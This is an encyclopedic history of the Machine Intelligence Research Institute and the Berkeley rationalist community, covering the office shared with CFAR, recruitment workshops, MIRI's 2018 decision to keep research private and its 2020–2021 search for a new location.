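# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Berkeley rationalist and AI safety community

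## The office shared with CFAR and the people it drew to Berkeley

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. MIRI (2016) described its work as basic research on technical questions about such systems, intended to help researchers design AI "that can be aligned with our interests". AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of Berkeley's AI safety community gathered around MIRI and a few neighbouring organisations, as did the overlapping community of "rationalists", who share an interest in clear reasoning. In 2013 MIRI took an office together with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. MIRI began to keep most of its research private in 2018, came close to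 leaving Berkeley in 2020 and 2021, and turned to public communication and policy in 2023.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the organisation in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with the stated purpose of creating a friendly, self-improving AI. Over the next few years Yudkowsky came to think that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would not necessarily follow human morality, and this risk became the institute's main subject. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, gives February 2005 as the date of the institute's move from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area.

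The rationalist community grew partly out of the institute's search for staff. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that a book on rationality might attract them. He later wrote a long run of posts for Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used those posts to seed a new community site, LessWrong. From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on the future of AI. In its review of 2009, as Timelines records, the institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and reported that many of its visiting fellows had first found the institute there. The institute was assessing its own success, but the 2003 message at least shows that recruitment was part of the plan from early on.

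CFAR grew out of the institute's work on AI risk. Anna Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008. According to a *New York Times* article quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out what to do about it. Two training camps ran that summer, and by July 2012 the project was a separate nonprofit with its present name.

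The parent organisation sold the Summit in December 2012 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. In April its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that it would do less public outreach and shift to mathematical research. Because the institute had just given up its conference, it was clearly useful to have CFAR next door running workshops for newcomers.

### The third floor of 2030 Addison Street

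In 2011 the institute worked from four apartments in downtown Berkeley. By early 2013 it and CFAR shared what MIRI called a "much-too-small office" on the edge of the city. At the end of June the two organisations took over the third floor of 2030 Addison Street, half a block from the downtown train station and two blocks from the University of California campus. MIRI expected the location to help it meet professors and students, and noted that the university ranked first in the world in mathematical logic, the field closest to its new research.

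MIRI named three benefits of sharing the office. Each organisation could use the other's rooms for short periods, such as when MIRI held a week-long research workshop. They could share printers and other equipment. Both could also gain from "interaction between our two communities", the benefit that matters for Berkeley. MIRI wrote this in the week of the move, so it is evidence only of what the tenants hoped for.

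Evidence of what followed is mostly testimony. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written in 2022 for effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good they can), attributes the area's standing as a hub to founder effects, meaning that others came because LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI were there early. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns the organisations' presence in the region and doesn't address whether sharing an office mattered.

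### How a newcomer became a colleague

A series of programmes, most run jointly by MIRI and CFAR, was the clearest link between the organisations and new arrivals. Each was more selective than a public meetup.

CFAR's own workshops reached the most people. They took around thirty participants at a time, mostly for general training in reasoning, and CFAR counted 909 alumni by July 2017. *The SF Bay Area*, a page on LessWrong, reports that CFAR's 2017 impact study found that having moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR was among the strongest predictors that a participant's expected impact had risen. The finding shows that some participants named CFAR as their reason for moving, but it is a correlation in CFAR's own data, and people keen enough to change cities for a workshop provider may have been heading for high-impact work anyway.

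The MIRI Summer Fellows program aimed more directly at research. CFAR first ran it for MIRI over three weeks in July 2015, and the funder Open Philanthropy later judged it "relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI". By MIRI's count, more than 170 people applied for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 applicants for 20 places the year before. CFAR and MIRI's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* describes the 2019 round. Mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers applied by the end of March, and finalists had interviews in the first half of April. Those admitted spent two weeks in August at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco, with free food and lodging. They studied CFAR's material on reasoning, then MIRI's view of AI risk, and then worked on open research problems with MIRI staff for several days.

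MIRI also brought candidates into the organisation as interns. It took six in the summer of 2018 and three more later that year, for about two and a half months each. When it reviewed the year, it wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two.

A third programme, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, was for programmers. It began in February 2018 and ran eight times that year. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director at the time, wrote that the four-and-a-half-day workshops were open only to people whom Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruiting, "arbitrarily deems" to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. The application form, *Apply*, asked about candidates' background in computer science and AI safety, and whether they had come across the rationality community before. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, participants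 came largely from groups whose thinking style seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers. Staff came mostly from MIRI and CFAR. MIRI paid all costs, including flights from anywhere in the world, and participants met at the Berkeley office for the two-hour drive to Bodega Bay.

Recruitment was one of several aims. CFAR's *January Newsletter* (2019) also listed building a wider community of computer scientists who understood the alignment problem, and improving CFAR's own teaching. MIRI reported that, of the 2018 participants, one had joined it full-time, four had taken internships, about ten had good prospects of joining within a year, and several others had gone to different safety organisations. MIRI added only three research staff that year, so even one immediate hire from eight workshops was a noticeable share. Later recruits took longer to join. MIRI (2020) announced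 that Blake Jones, a veteran of low-level software such as the Solaris operating system, was joining its research team after a study fellowship that had begun in late 2019.

A job requirement and social contact both tied this route to Berkeley. Soares told applicants that they had to be physically in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting, and offered help with relocation. Soares also conceded that many people find MIRI's outlook weird at first, and that some come round only after months or years of exposure. Soares listed books, both kinds of workshop, and "just hanging out with folks in or near MIRI" among the ways to get that exposure. Someone already living in Berkeley could do the last of these on any evening. Such contact mattered more after MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most results private, because outsiders then had less published work to judge the institute by.

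The office played a modest part in this. By 2018 the teaching took place in Bodega Bay, while people met in the Berkeley rooms and the few who got through worked there.

### Shared people and the revival of LessWrong

The organisations also shared staff and administration. In 2018 Salamon was president of CFAR, sat on MIRI's board and helped to run some of MIRI's recruiting events. CFAR handled much of the administration for the team behind LessWrong. That tie continued with Lightcone Infrastructure, which now runs the site. A Lightcone member explained in *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* that the organisation's 2022 accounts would be published as part of CFAR's.

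The return of LessWrong is the best-documented example of what these overlaps could produce, though the connection is not a simple one. The site had gone quiet by the mid-2010s. Oliver Habryka and a contributor who writes under the name Vaniver were among those who revived it as LessWrong 2.0, which had its launch party in Berkeley in April 2018. Two years later, in a discussion of whether the community should stay in the city, a MIRI employee cited the revival as an example of what a hub makes possible. Habryka thought it very unlikely that he would have started the project without knowing Vaniver socially, and the employee believed that both had come to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there.

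Vaniver corrected this account, replying that the groundwork for the revival dated from Vaniver's years in Austin, Texas. Distance had probably helped, because someone with a lively local scene might have ignored the website's decline and gone to parties. Meeting in person still mattered, and Vaniver flew to CFAR alumni reunions and the community's winter solstice gatherings. Vaniver moved to the Bay Area only in October 2016, for a job at MIRI, and would not have moved except for an organisation of that kind. Habryka's decision to take on the project became firmer a few months later, at what Vaniver remembered as a New Year's house party.

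From then on, living in the same city helped, because the two could easily meet each other and the other people whose support they needed. But Vaniver recalled that the meetings with Yudkowsky were mostly arranged without a chance encounter, and was unsure whether video calls would have worked as well.

The people involved were recalling events from some years earlier, and their accounts agree on the main points. Vaniver came to Berkeley because MIRI was there, and had kept in touch before that through CFAR's reunions. The idea started elsewhere. Nobody in the exchange credited the Addison Street office. Event Horizon, a rationalist group house, has a better claim to credit. In a comment under Ben Hoffman's *Humans need places* (2018), someone who worked on the new site thanked the house's residents for giving the work a home and called them "a big help in making LW2 happen".

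### The office as a community centre

In its 2013 announcement, MIRI asked people to get in touch before visiting the Addison Street office, because staff kept irregular hours and could not receive "drop in" visitors. In an undated guide for visitors, MIRI offered to ask whether any of its friends had a spare room, but it still assumed a planned trip. By contrast, Hoffman recalled that CFAR's office had informally served as the community's gathering place in past years, until CFAR concentrated on other work and left that role unfilled.

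By early 2018, Sarah Spikes had become a contact person for people new to the area but had little to offer them, since most of the interesting conversation took place in private houses among people who already knew one another. In February, Spikes started a weekly effective altruism meetup in CFAR's office. To reach the room, participants had to get through a gate that was sometimes locked, a locked door and a locked elevator. Another local organiser said that the building's management required these controls and that CFAR had been less strict before. As far as the organiser knew, MIRI had never regularly hosted open gatherings on non-technical subjects in its own rooms.

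A commenter on *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH* had heard that the office's landlord refused every request to improve the space, even when the tenants offered to pay. Someone replied that MIRI and CFAR found this unacceptable and had a plan to move, but that property in Berkeley "is a difficult problem to solve quickly".

In March 2018 Spikes opened a separate space, the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub (REACH). It occupied the ground floor of Event Horizon, which had held an earlier MIRI and CFAR office and later a café where rationalists met. Spikes personally paid the first two months' rent, $4,500 a month, then turned to crowdfunding after a grant application failed. By early summer REACH was hosting three to six events a week and had two guest rooms for travellers. Spikes counted 50 visitors in one week of April, though some people may have been counted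 twice.

People disagreed about whether Berkeley needed it, and nobody had the data to settle the question. A visitor from Prague argued in the same comments that waiting a minute at CFAR's door was a trivial inconvenience, and that an office put people in the mood to work. The visitor also worried that newcomers might settle for the easy space and never try to enter the closed circles where they would gain more. Supporters answered that small inconveniences determine whether casual events happen. They said that ringing a bell and fetching a busy employee felt like an imposition, and that paying someone to answer CFAR's door all day would cost around $40,000 a year, not far below REACH's rent.

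Ray Arnold, who admitted to being biased in the project's favour, wrote in *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* (2018) that Berkeley did not feel like home until one of the weekly meetups at REACH. Arnold had moved from New York several months before and had both old and new friends in the area. Hoffman argued that people who support recruitment into a community have a duty to give matching support to those who arrive. Enough donors agreed to cover the basic rent, and Spikes signed a lease that began in August 2018.

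The shared tenancy, which dated from 2013, ended by January 2019 at the latest, since both organisations moved that month and neither described the other as moving in with it. MIRI moved into a larger Berkeley office in early January. It had spent about $300,000 more than planned to secure, renovate and equip the office, partly so that researchers could concentrate. CFAR moved to 2036 Bancroft Way, a few blocks from its old building, and promised an open house for its "new community space". Their joint workshops for computer scientists continued until the pandemic stopped them in early 2020.

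## The 2018 decision to keep research private by default

On Thanksgiving 2018, MIRI announced a policy that Nate Soares called "nondisclosed-by-default". Most new findings would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI made "an explicit decision" to release them, which would usually require a specific safety benefit. The policy stood out because AI researchers routinely post papers on a free public archive before peer review. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called it the most extreme reaction Axios reporters had yet seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

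The rule allowed exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined in 2019, MIRI agreed that Hubinger's research would stay public unless it seemed to carry a real risk. Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that the reason was the need to collaborate with other safety and machine learning researchers. A colleague replied that a research programme should be public, without much bureaucracy, if everyone working on it thought it obviously should be. The colleague saw the rule as a way to spare researchers from deciding too early.

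MIRI also continued to publish some of its older work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner embedded in the world should think and decide. In 2018 Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency*, which traced the field's main problems to the fact that an agent is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than that world. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a framework that derives the boundary between an agent and its environment from how one chooses to divide up a situation. The usual model of an agent assumes a fixed boundary across which inputs and outputs pass. The same year Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a way to model reasoning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the reasoner can consider. MIRI (2020) warned that such public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

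### An alternative to gradient descent

MIRI's largest private effort was a programme it had begun in 2017, based on ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, in which a computer measures how wrong the system's output is, adjusts the system's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The method works, but it produces systems whose inner workings are hard to interpret. Soares worried that such a system might end up with aims quite different from the ones its makers had trained it towards, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution had selected them for passing on their genes.

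MIRI therefore wanted new low-level foundations for optimisation, as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to aim from the start. These foundations didn't have to compete on speed or efficiency. Staff also looked for parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and ran software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had tested that way before. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a strongly mathematical programming language. Soares called the work "blue sky" research and warned that its algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

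MIRI measured success by what it called deconfusion, which meant making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused by questions such as what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. Soares thought that people were still similarly confused about ideas like "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI. Salamon said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would look "mostly inane".

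### Soares's case for privacy

MIRI's first reason for keeping research private was speed. Its staff regarded advanced AI as a likely cause of catastrophe, and many were alarmed by how fast machine learning was progressing. Soares also expected deconfusion to be serial work, in which some confusions can't be cleared up until others have been. Explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders would take time away from that work. He thought other groups were already doing plenty of outreach and that MIRI's advantage lay in research.

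Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from early results. The physicist Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. MIRI's best-known results were more like Faraday's notes. Logical induction, for instance, is a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and practising machine learning researchers had no use for it. Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood why anyone had written them. His argument is fair for the average AI engineer but weaker for the few outsiders working on the same confusions, and he conceded that losing collaboration with them was a real drawback.

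The argument about AI capabilities rests on a contrast between two pieces of mathematics. A computer normally rounds its numbers, so small errors creep into its results. In interval arithmetic, it keeps a lower and an upper bound instead. For a number between 1.9 and 2.1, it would give a square root between 1.378 and 1.450. This guarantees a limit on the error but doesn't make the calculation faster. If MIRI's insights were of this kind, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

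Probability theory, by contrast, can't classify photographs on its own, and an engineer can build an image classifier while hardly thinking about it. Yet it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and it still shapes how they understand their algorithms. A similar insight might help AI developers years later in a way nobody foresaw. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a given insight would be, and concluded that MIRI should delay publishing, possibly for a long time.

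This argument is weaker if existing methods were already close to human-level AI, because MIRI's ideas would then have had little chance to speed anything up. Soares acknowledged this, but MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if there was little. The argument's bigger gap is that Soares offered no test for when an idea had become safe to release, beyond the expectation that people would judge better later. He also noted that waiting would give others less time to build on a result and might lead them to waste effort finding it again.

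The remaining major reason was that secrecy would help researchers think more freely. Soares reported that many at MIRI flinched away from new ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas could be dangerous. People said they could think more freely at closed retreats, or in rooms set aside for discussions that everyone knew would stay private. Under the new rule, researchers could share an idea with colleagues before checking whether it was safe, as long as the check happened before MIRI made the idea public. The evidence for this benefit is self-reports by staff, including Soares. David Manheim, commenting on LessWrong, recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people also avoid publicly discussing the threats they want to prevent, and agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses "imposes a real cost".

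### The predicted costs and the record

Soares predicted that the policy would have five drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, do less to help researchers elsewhere, get less useful feedback, struggle more to raise money, and face the social and logistical burdens of keeping secrets. MIRI planned to work hard on recruiting. Soares was not very worried about the lost help to outsiders, and expected MIRI to bear most of the other drawbacks in full.

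Recruiting held up at first. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to add around ten research staff in two years. It added three in 2018. By December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported, the research staff had grown by eight, and a ninth person due in February would bring the team to 20. MIRI narrowly missed its goal, but its research staff grew more in the first full year under the announced rule than in the year before. But the pool of candidates had widened just as the flow of papers shrank, because the new programme could use good engineers from many backgrounds, whereas MIRI had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI also paid for other ways to get to know potential recruits. It spent about $170,000 on internships in 2018, and most hires and job trials came through its workshops for computer scientists.

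MIRI planned to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, but hiring slowed sharply in 2020. In a reply to *Is MIRI actually hiring and does Buck Shlegeris still work* (2021), Salamon blamed the pandemic and the regrouping of some research programmes. Salamon knew of three recent hires, all for niche positions. The applicant who had asked the question was not convinced, and in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022) guessed that MIRI had stopped needing programmers. The applicant added that, with no research to read, candidates had to judge MIRI by its website, parts of which were years out of date. A former staff member replied that keeping public pages current had not been a priority for anyone.

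The effect on outside researchers is harder to measure. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Rob Bensinger, 2018) opened the announcement to discussion on LessWrong, where several commenters raised specific worries. One, who was planning a dissertation on AI agents with limited aims, expected to be frustrated at duplicating insights MIRI already had. Donald Hobson pointed to people who might join MIRI in five years and were learning the field from its papers, and suggested posting even "rough scraps" once MIRI understood an area well enough to be confident that it was safe. Ben Pace thought the rule was sensible for a group that needed to concentrate but "a very bad strategy" for building up the field.

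MIRI's own scores for 2018 give these forecasts some support. Garrabrant, MIRI's research lead, had predicted how much progress its published work would show in each area of agent foundations, on a scale where 3 meant modest progress and 1 meant limited progress. Decision theory scored 2 against a predicted 3, work on how an agent models the world around it scored 1 against 3, and work on building trustworthy successor agents scored 1 against 2. The other categories matched the predictions. MIRI explained that more of the year's research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected. It cautioned that the scores did not measure its overall progress, but they do show that outsiders received less than Garrabrant had predicted.

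The same LessWrong discussion contains a small sample of the feedback MIRI was giving up. John Maxwell noticed that MIRI used "optimisation" for both finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function and an agent changing the world to suit its preferences, which he thought had little in common. Charlie Steiner wondered what could replace neural networks and gradient descent, since any model that recognises cats will be complicated whatever it is made of. Both points concerned the basis of the new programme, but readers had only a few general paragraphs to work from and could not check whether MIRI's researchers had good answers.

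MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in 2018, 12% less than the year before, and the number of new donors fell by 27%. The decision to keep research private can't explain much of that decline, because MIRI announced it only in late November. MIRI attributed its exceptional 2017 total to a cryptocurrency boom. By December 2020, it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, had given $1.4 million in 2018, so its support roughly tripled while most of the research was private. MIRI's spending about doubled over the same two years, from $3.75 million to slightly more than $7.4 million.

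Support from donors other than Open Philanthropy fell from about $3.7 million in 2018 to about $2 million in 2020, while Open Philanthropy's share rose from about a quarter to more than two thirds. Keeping research private may have put off donors who had little else to judge MIRI by, but there are other possible explanations. A single donor gave $1.02 million in 2018, and MIRI held no formal fundraiser in the winter of 2020, partly because its plans were unsettled.

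### Secrecy among colleagues

Evidence about the social burden of secrecy comes mainly from a dispute in 2021, and much of it concerns a time before the formal rule. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive around 2017, when its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. By Taylor's account, many researchers had secret projects, and MIRI told staff not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had such a project. Staff were to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

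Taylor also reported being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would bring that date closer. If Taylor's memory is right, the caution extended beyond technical results to a topic the local community cared about a great deal.

Soares replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting these experiences as Taylor recalled them, but had misconstrued some of the conversations. Soares's detailed correction concerned a plan for getting through the arrival of advanced AI safely. In that reply, Soares did not dispute the instruction about colleagues' projects.

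Commenters disagreed about whether such an instruction made sense. One said secrecy between colleagues "seems nuts", because people who understand the alignment problem need to talk to each other without asking permission. Another answered that armies, intelligence agencies and ordinary companies all limit information to those who need it, since even trustworthy people sometimes slip up. Taylor objected that MIRI's instruction concealed only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would tell a rival almost nothing. This is a good answer to the comparison with armies and companies, because staff could have said they had a secret project while keeping its content just as well protected.

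The arrangement Taylor described also fits poorly with the reasons Soares gave in 2018. Soares wanted researchers to share ideas freely inside MIRI and worry about the outside world later, whereas the earlier instruction restricted talk inside MIRI. Taylor had left before the new rule and could not say how colleagues worked under it, so the post is testimony about secrecy in 2017 and a poor guide to what the 2018 decision changed.

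Under the rule, MIRI said less in public but stayed close to its neighbours in Berkeley. By 2019 the LessWrong team had offices in the same building, and its members welcomed Hubinger's arrival by inviting him downstairs. In the 2021 discussion, someone defending MIRI against the charge of being an advocacy group argued that it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years". That was an exaggeration, since MIRI had published *Embedded Agency* and other work, but it suggests how little MIRI seemed to have published, even to a sympathetic reader.

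### "Largely failed"

Soares had predicted that privacy would significantly speed up the research overall, but MIRI's yearly reports describe slow progress. In its review of 2018, MIRI called the work steady but significantly slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. In December 2019, Soares still felt less confused each week, but he was disappointed by how much time had gone into repairing basic ideas. He expected more exciting results "reasonably soon".

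A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. Soares could not say whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. The two shifted their efforts partly because they thought the work was moving too slowly to be ready before advanced AI arrived. Some staff left MIRI as it turned away from the research that had suited them. Others tried to rescue the programme or moved on to different experiments. MIRI later dated this engineering-heavy phase to 2017 to 2020.

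The programme's failure alone doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. A team of 20 at most was trying to replace the method behind most of modern AI, which was unlikely to succeed whether or not the work was public. No other group attempted the same programme in public, so there is nothing to compare it with. MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, including those developed in the open. Secrecy may have contributed to poor execution if an outside critic would have spotted a flaw early, but it is just as possible that MIRI would have reached the same dead end if it had published its work.

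MIRI did publish much of its agent foundations research. In a comment on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. This was one insider's opinion about a different kind of research from the work MIRI kept private. The comparison is still relevant to influence, because other people could only take up ideas they had been able to read.

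Secrecy made the failure less instructive. In 2018 Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, welcomed the experiment because it would generate "data for the community" about what happens when a research group stops publishing. The community learned that a group could do this and still hire and raise money for at least two years. It learned much less about the research, because people who couldn't see the work had no way to choose among Soares's three explanations. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* favoured the idea of one central organisation, open on the inside and closed to the outside, where the best researchers could share risky ideas safely, but said that MIRI had not lived up to it.

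## The plan to leave Berkeley and the decision to stay

In March 2020, when the pandemic made its Berkeley office unavailable, MIRI moved most of its work to more rural areas. Many researchers spent the year in shared houses where they quarantined and worked together. MIRI spent more that year than the $6.8 million it had expected, largely because of the cost of relocating staff and taking precautions.

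In its December update, MIRI reported that many researchers had found "surprisingly large benefits" in living somewhere quieter with several colleagues. Research felt easier to coordinate, and people changed course sooner, most notably by turning away from the private programme begun in 2017. Staff had noticed that small research retreats produced unusually good conversations. They suspected that novelty and a fixed end date were only part of the reason, and they hoped to build a workplace with some of the same quality every day. These were the staff's own impressions, and they didn't separate the effect of the countryside from the effect of living with colleagues, which staff could have done in Berkeley.

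MIRI's staff had been considering a move for several years because of the Bay Area's housing crisis, other failures of government, the local culture and the risk that things would suddenly get worse. In autumn 2020 an employee told LessWrong readers that MIRI was "very seriously considering" leaving soon, and that nobody should choose where to live assuming it would stay. The main options were the area around Toronto and the north-eastern United States, especially New Hampshire. Staff were discussing air quality, reliable electricity, ease of hiring and immigration, and unlikely dangers such as a nuclear attack. They also thought a place's culture could make it easier or harder to be patient and intellectually experimental, because people copy the habits of those around them.

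### At least 400 people and no agreed destination

The warning came during a wider argument over whether the whole rationalist community should leave Berkeley. A MIRI employee writing as mingyuan, who was speaking personally and not for MIRI, had started the argument in September. Mingyuan wrote that people had complained about Berkeley ever since the first rationalists settled there, but they all had different places in mind, from Prague to a private island. Each person would gain from moving only if enough friends and employers went to the same place, so even people who disliked Berkeley had good reason to stay until others left. The pandemic had made moving easier, since people were working remotely and had already given up many of the group houses, but they still hadn't agreed on where to go.

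In November mingyuan estimated how many people a move would involve. Before the pandemic there had been about 30 rationalist group houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. At five people each, that makes 190 residents. Mingyuan assumed that about half the community lived in such houses, which gives 380 people, and estimated the total as "at least 400". The true number was probably higher, since organisers had sold nearly 300 tickets for the 2019 winter solstice gathering and open meetups usually drew about 150 people, with different people each time. If only a third of the community lived in group houses, the same number of houses would give a total of 570.

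Mingyuan and some housemates also went through a list of all the rationalists they knew and could think of only five who might follow MIRI to rural New Hampshire. This was a guess, and a city would presumably have attracted more, but mingyuan thought the result "really quite bad" and argued that MIRI was giving the problem too little weight. Whenever people had diagrammed the community's friendships and working ties, they had found a single connected network, so no group could leave without disrupting the rest. MIRI would also find it hard to leave alone because of its ties to CFAR and LessWrong.

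Oliver Habryka suspected that the rationalist community as a whole would barely exist without the Berkeley hub, in which case a botched move could end it. Mingyuan wasn't sure that Habryka was right, because local groups elsewhere might have been stronger if Berkeley had not drawn away so many of their members. Vaniver also had doubts, and thought there would still have been communities in the Bay Area, New York, Boston and Seattle if MIRI had always been in Oxford. In Vaniver's view, having everyone in one place helped people get work done, but a healthy group near every major university would be better for recruitment.

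Vaniver also expected the Bay Area community to survive MIRI's departure, because it had mostly survived quarantine and because OpenAI and probably Open Philanthropy would stay. This is compatible with much of what Habryka believed, since the community could need the hub even if the hub could survive without MIRI.

The other big disagreement was about safety. Mingyuan found the fear of widespread political violence in America hard to understand, and doubted that rural areas, which are often polarised and have many guns, would be safer than cities. Mingyuan also argued that people with a car and a passport would have time to get out if things went wrong. Vaniver worried that the Bay Area would become more hostile month by month after the community had wasted its best chance to move together. Another participant recalled Vaniver arguing that anyone who expects a country to fall apart within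 ten years should leave immediately, because trying to time it is a mistake.

Some people suggested ways around the coordination problem. One proposed copying the libertarians who had picked New Hampshire as their destination. The community would consult MIRI, CFAR and other organisations, vote on a place, and then set up an assurance contract, in which people promise to move once enough others have signed. Another pointed out that a second hub would need only a critical mass of people, not a consensus or a mass departure from Berkeley. Mingyuan, who disliked living in the Bay Area more than most, still recommended staying. The fallback was Boston if people had to leave California, and Oxford if they had to leave the country.

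### Looking for 20 acres

MIRI continued its search. In spring 2021, MIRI employee Rob Bensinger announced that the organization was moving "with high probability" and might well choose a place within six weeks.

MIRI wanted a campus, or a few buildings that could grow into one, in a calm place close to nature but within driving distance of a city. The property needed at least 20 acres, ideally 50 or more, permission to build, and rooms that researchers could use without six months of preparation. The nearby town had to be safe, walkable and affordable. The location also had to appeal to visiting friends, colleagues and possible recruits, so MIRI preferred places with a major airport and good access to the Bay Area. Staff also wanted to avoid political violence and any government likely to turn against technologists.

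Very few places met all these conditions. After hundreds of hours of work, the searchers had cut their lists to 30 relatively promising parts of the United States. The biggest constraint was finding a suitable property for sale. They had heard good things about Madison, Wisconsin, for example, but everything on the market there was falling apart.

Bellingham and Peekskill were the leading candidates because both had properties that could work. Bellingham, a town of 90,000 in Washington State, lies between Seattle and Vancouver. Its site was in a quiet forest with many walking trails, and homes in the town cost about 40% as much per square foot as in Berkeley. Peekskill, a town of 24,000 on the Hudson River, is 65 to 75 minutes by train from New York City. Its sites needed less construction, and MIRI was much more interested in being near New York than near Seattle or Vancouver. Bensinger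 could imagine a chain of rationalist communities along the railway line. Southern New Hampshire, Austin and Reno were also in the top five, though the searchers had found no suitable campus in any of them.

Bensinger gave a 50% chance to a move to Bellingham, Peekskill or somewhere similar, and the other 50% to largely abandoning the campus idea in favor of offices in a city like Reno.

Recruitment drew the sharpest criticism. An Open Philanthropy employee, speaking personally, felt "pretty bad" about both towns and worried that their distance from major cities would make it much harder for MIRI to hire good people. Candidates with working partners would be the most likely to refuse, because couples can find two jobs much more easily in a large metropolitan area. The warning mattered because hiring had already slowed sharply in 2020. Someone else replied that a researcher could live in New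 York and commute against the main flow of passengers, but people who had lived outside the city thought that an hour's train ride to Grand Central in practice meant a journey of two hours or more.

The climate was another difficulty. One person with severe seasonal depression, who expected to move with MIRI, estimated about a 40% chance of giving up on the plan within a year or two if the new home was near Seattle. Several people warned that Bellingham was cloudy and so far north that the winter sun set at around 4:30 p.m.

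### The reasons for staying

On 28 June, Blake Borgeson, the MIRI board member who had coordinated the search, announced that MIRI would stay in the Bay Area unless a new reason to leave came up. The main reason was that its strategy was unsettled. Its largest research programme had failed, and MIRI did not know what it would look like in two or five years, so it did not want to pay the large up-front cost of moving on a guess.

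The two leading towns had also become less appealing. Bellingham seemed increasingly isolated, and MIRI had become more worried about its lack of winter light. The area around Peekskill has some of the country's highest rates of Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection that can have lasting effects. MIRI thought the risk of disability might be high enough to rule the area out, but ended the search before it finished investigating the risk.

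Borgeson called the public comments important input but did not give the loss of the Berkeley community as a reason for staying. The closest reason was a concern about isolation, meaning Bellingham's distance from big cities. Mingyuan's argument may have influenced individual staff members, but little in MIRI's own explanation suggests that it decided the matter.

MIRI kept its base in Berkeley, but for the next year or so it planned to put less emphasis on working from there and expected some staff to live and work elsewhere. This relaxed the residence requirement that had helped to bring recruits to the city.

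### The Lightcone Offices

In August 2021, two months after MIRI's announcement, the LessWrong team opened the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace in Berkeley for people working on AI risk, effective altruism and rationality. The timing is not evidence that MIRI's decision prompted the opening.

Lightcone (2023) estimated that 500 to 600 people used the offices in all, including guests and people who came only for parties. The team had keycard records for members but not for guests, so the total is partly a guess. Three organisations, FAR, AI Impacts and Encultured, had their main offices there. The offices cost $70,000 a month in rent, about $35,000 in food and drink, and about $5,000 in contractors, not counting the team's time.

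In late January 2023, Lightcone told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka had assumed that the surrounding community was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping it grow was valuable. Doubts about this had been building for some time and grew much stronger when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruism, collapsed in late 2022. Habryka also thought that people worried about AI risk had played a large part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might have made the danger worse.

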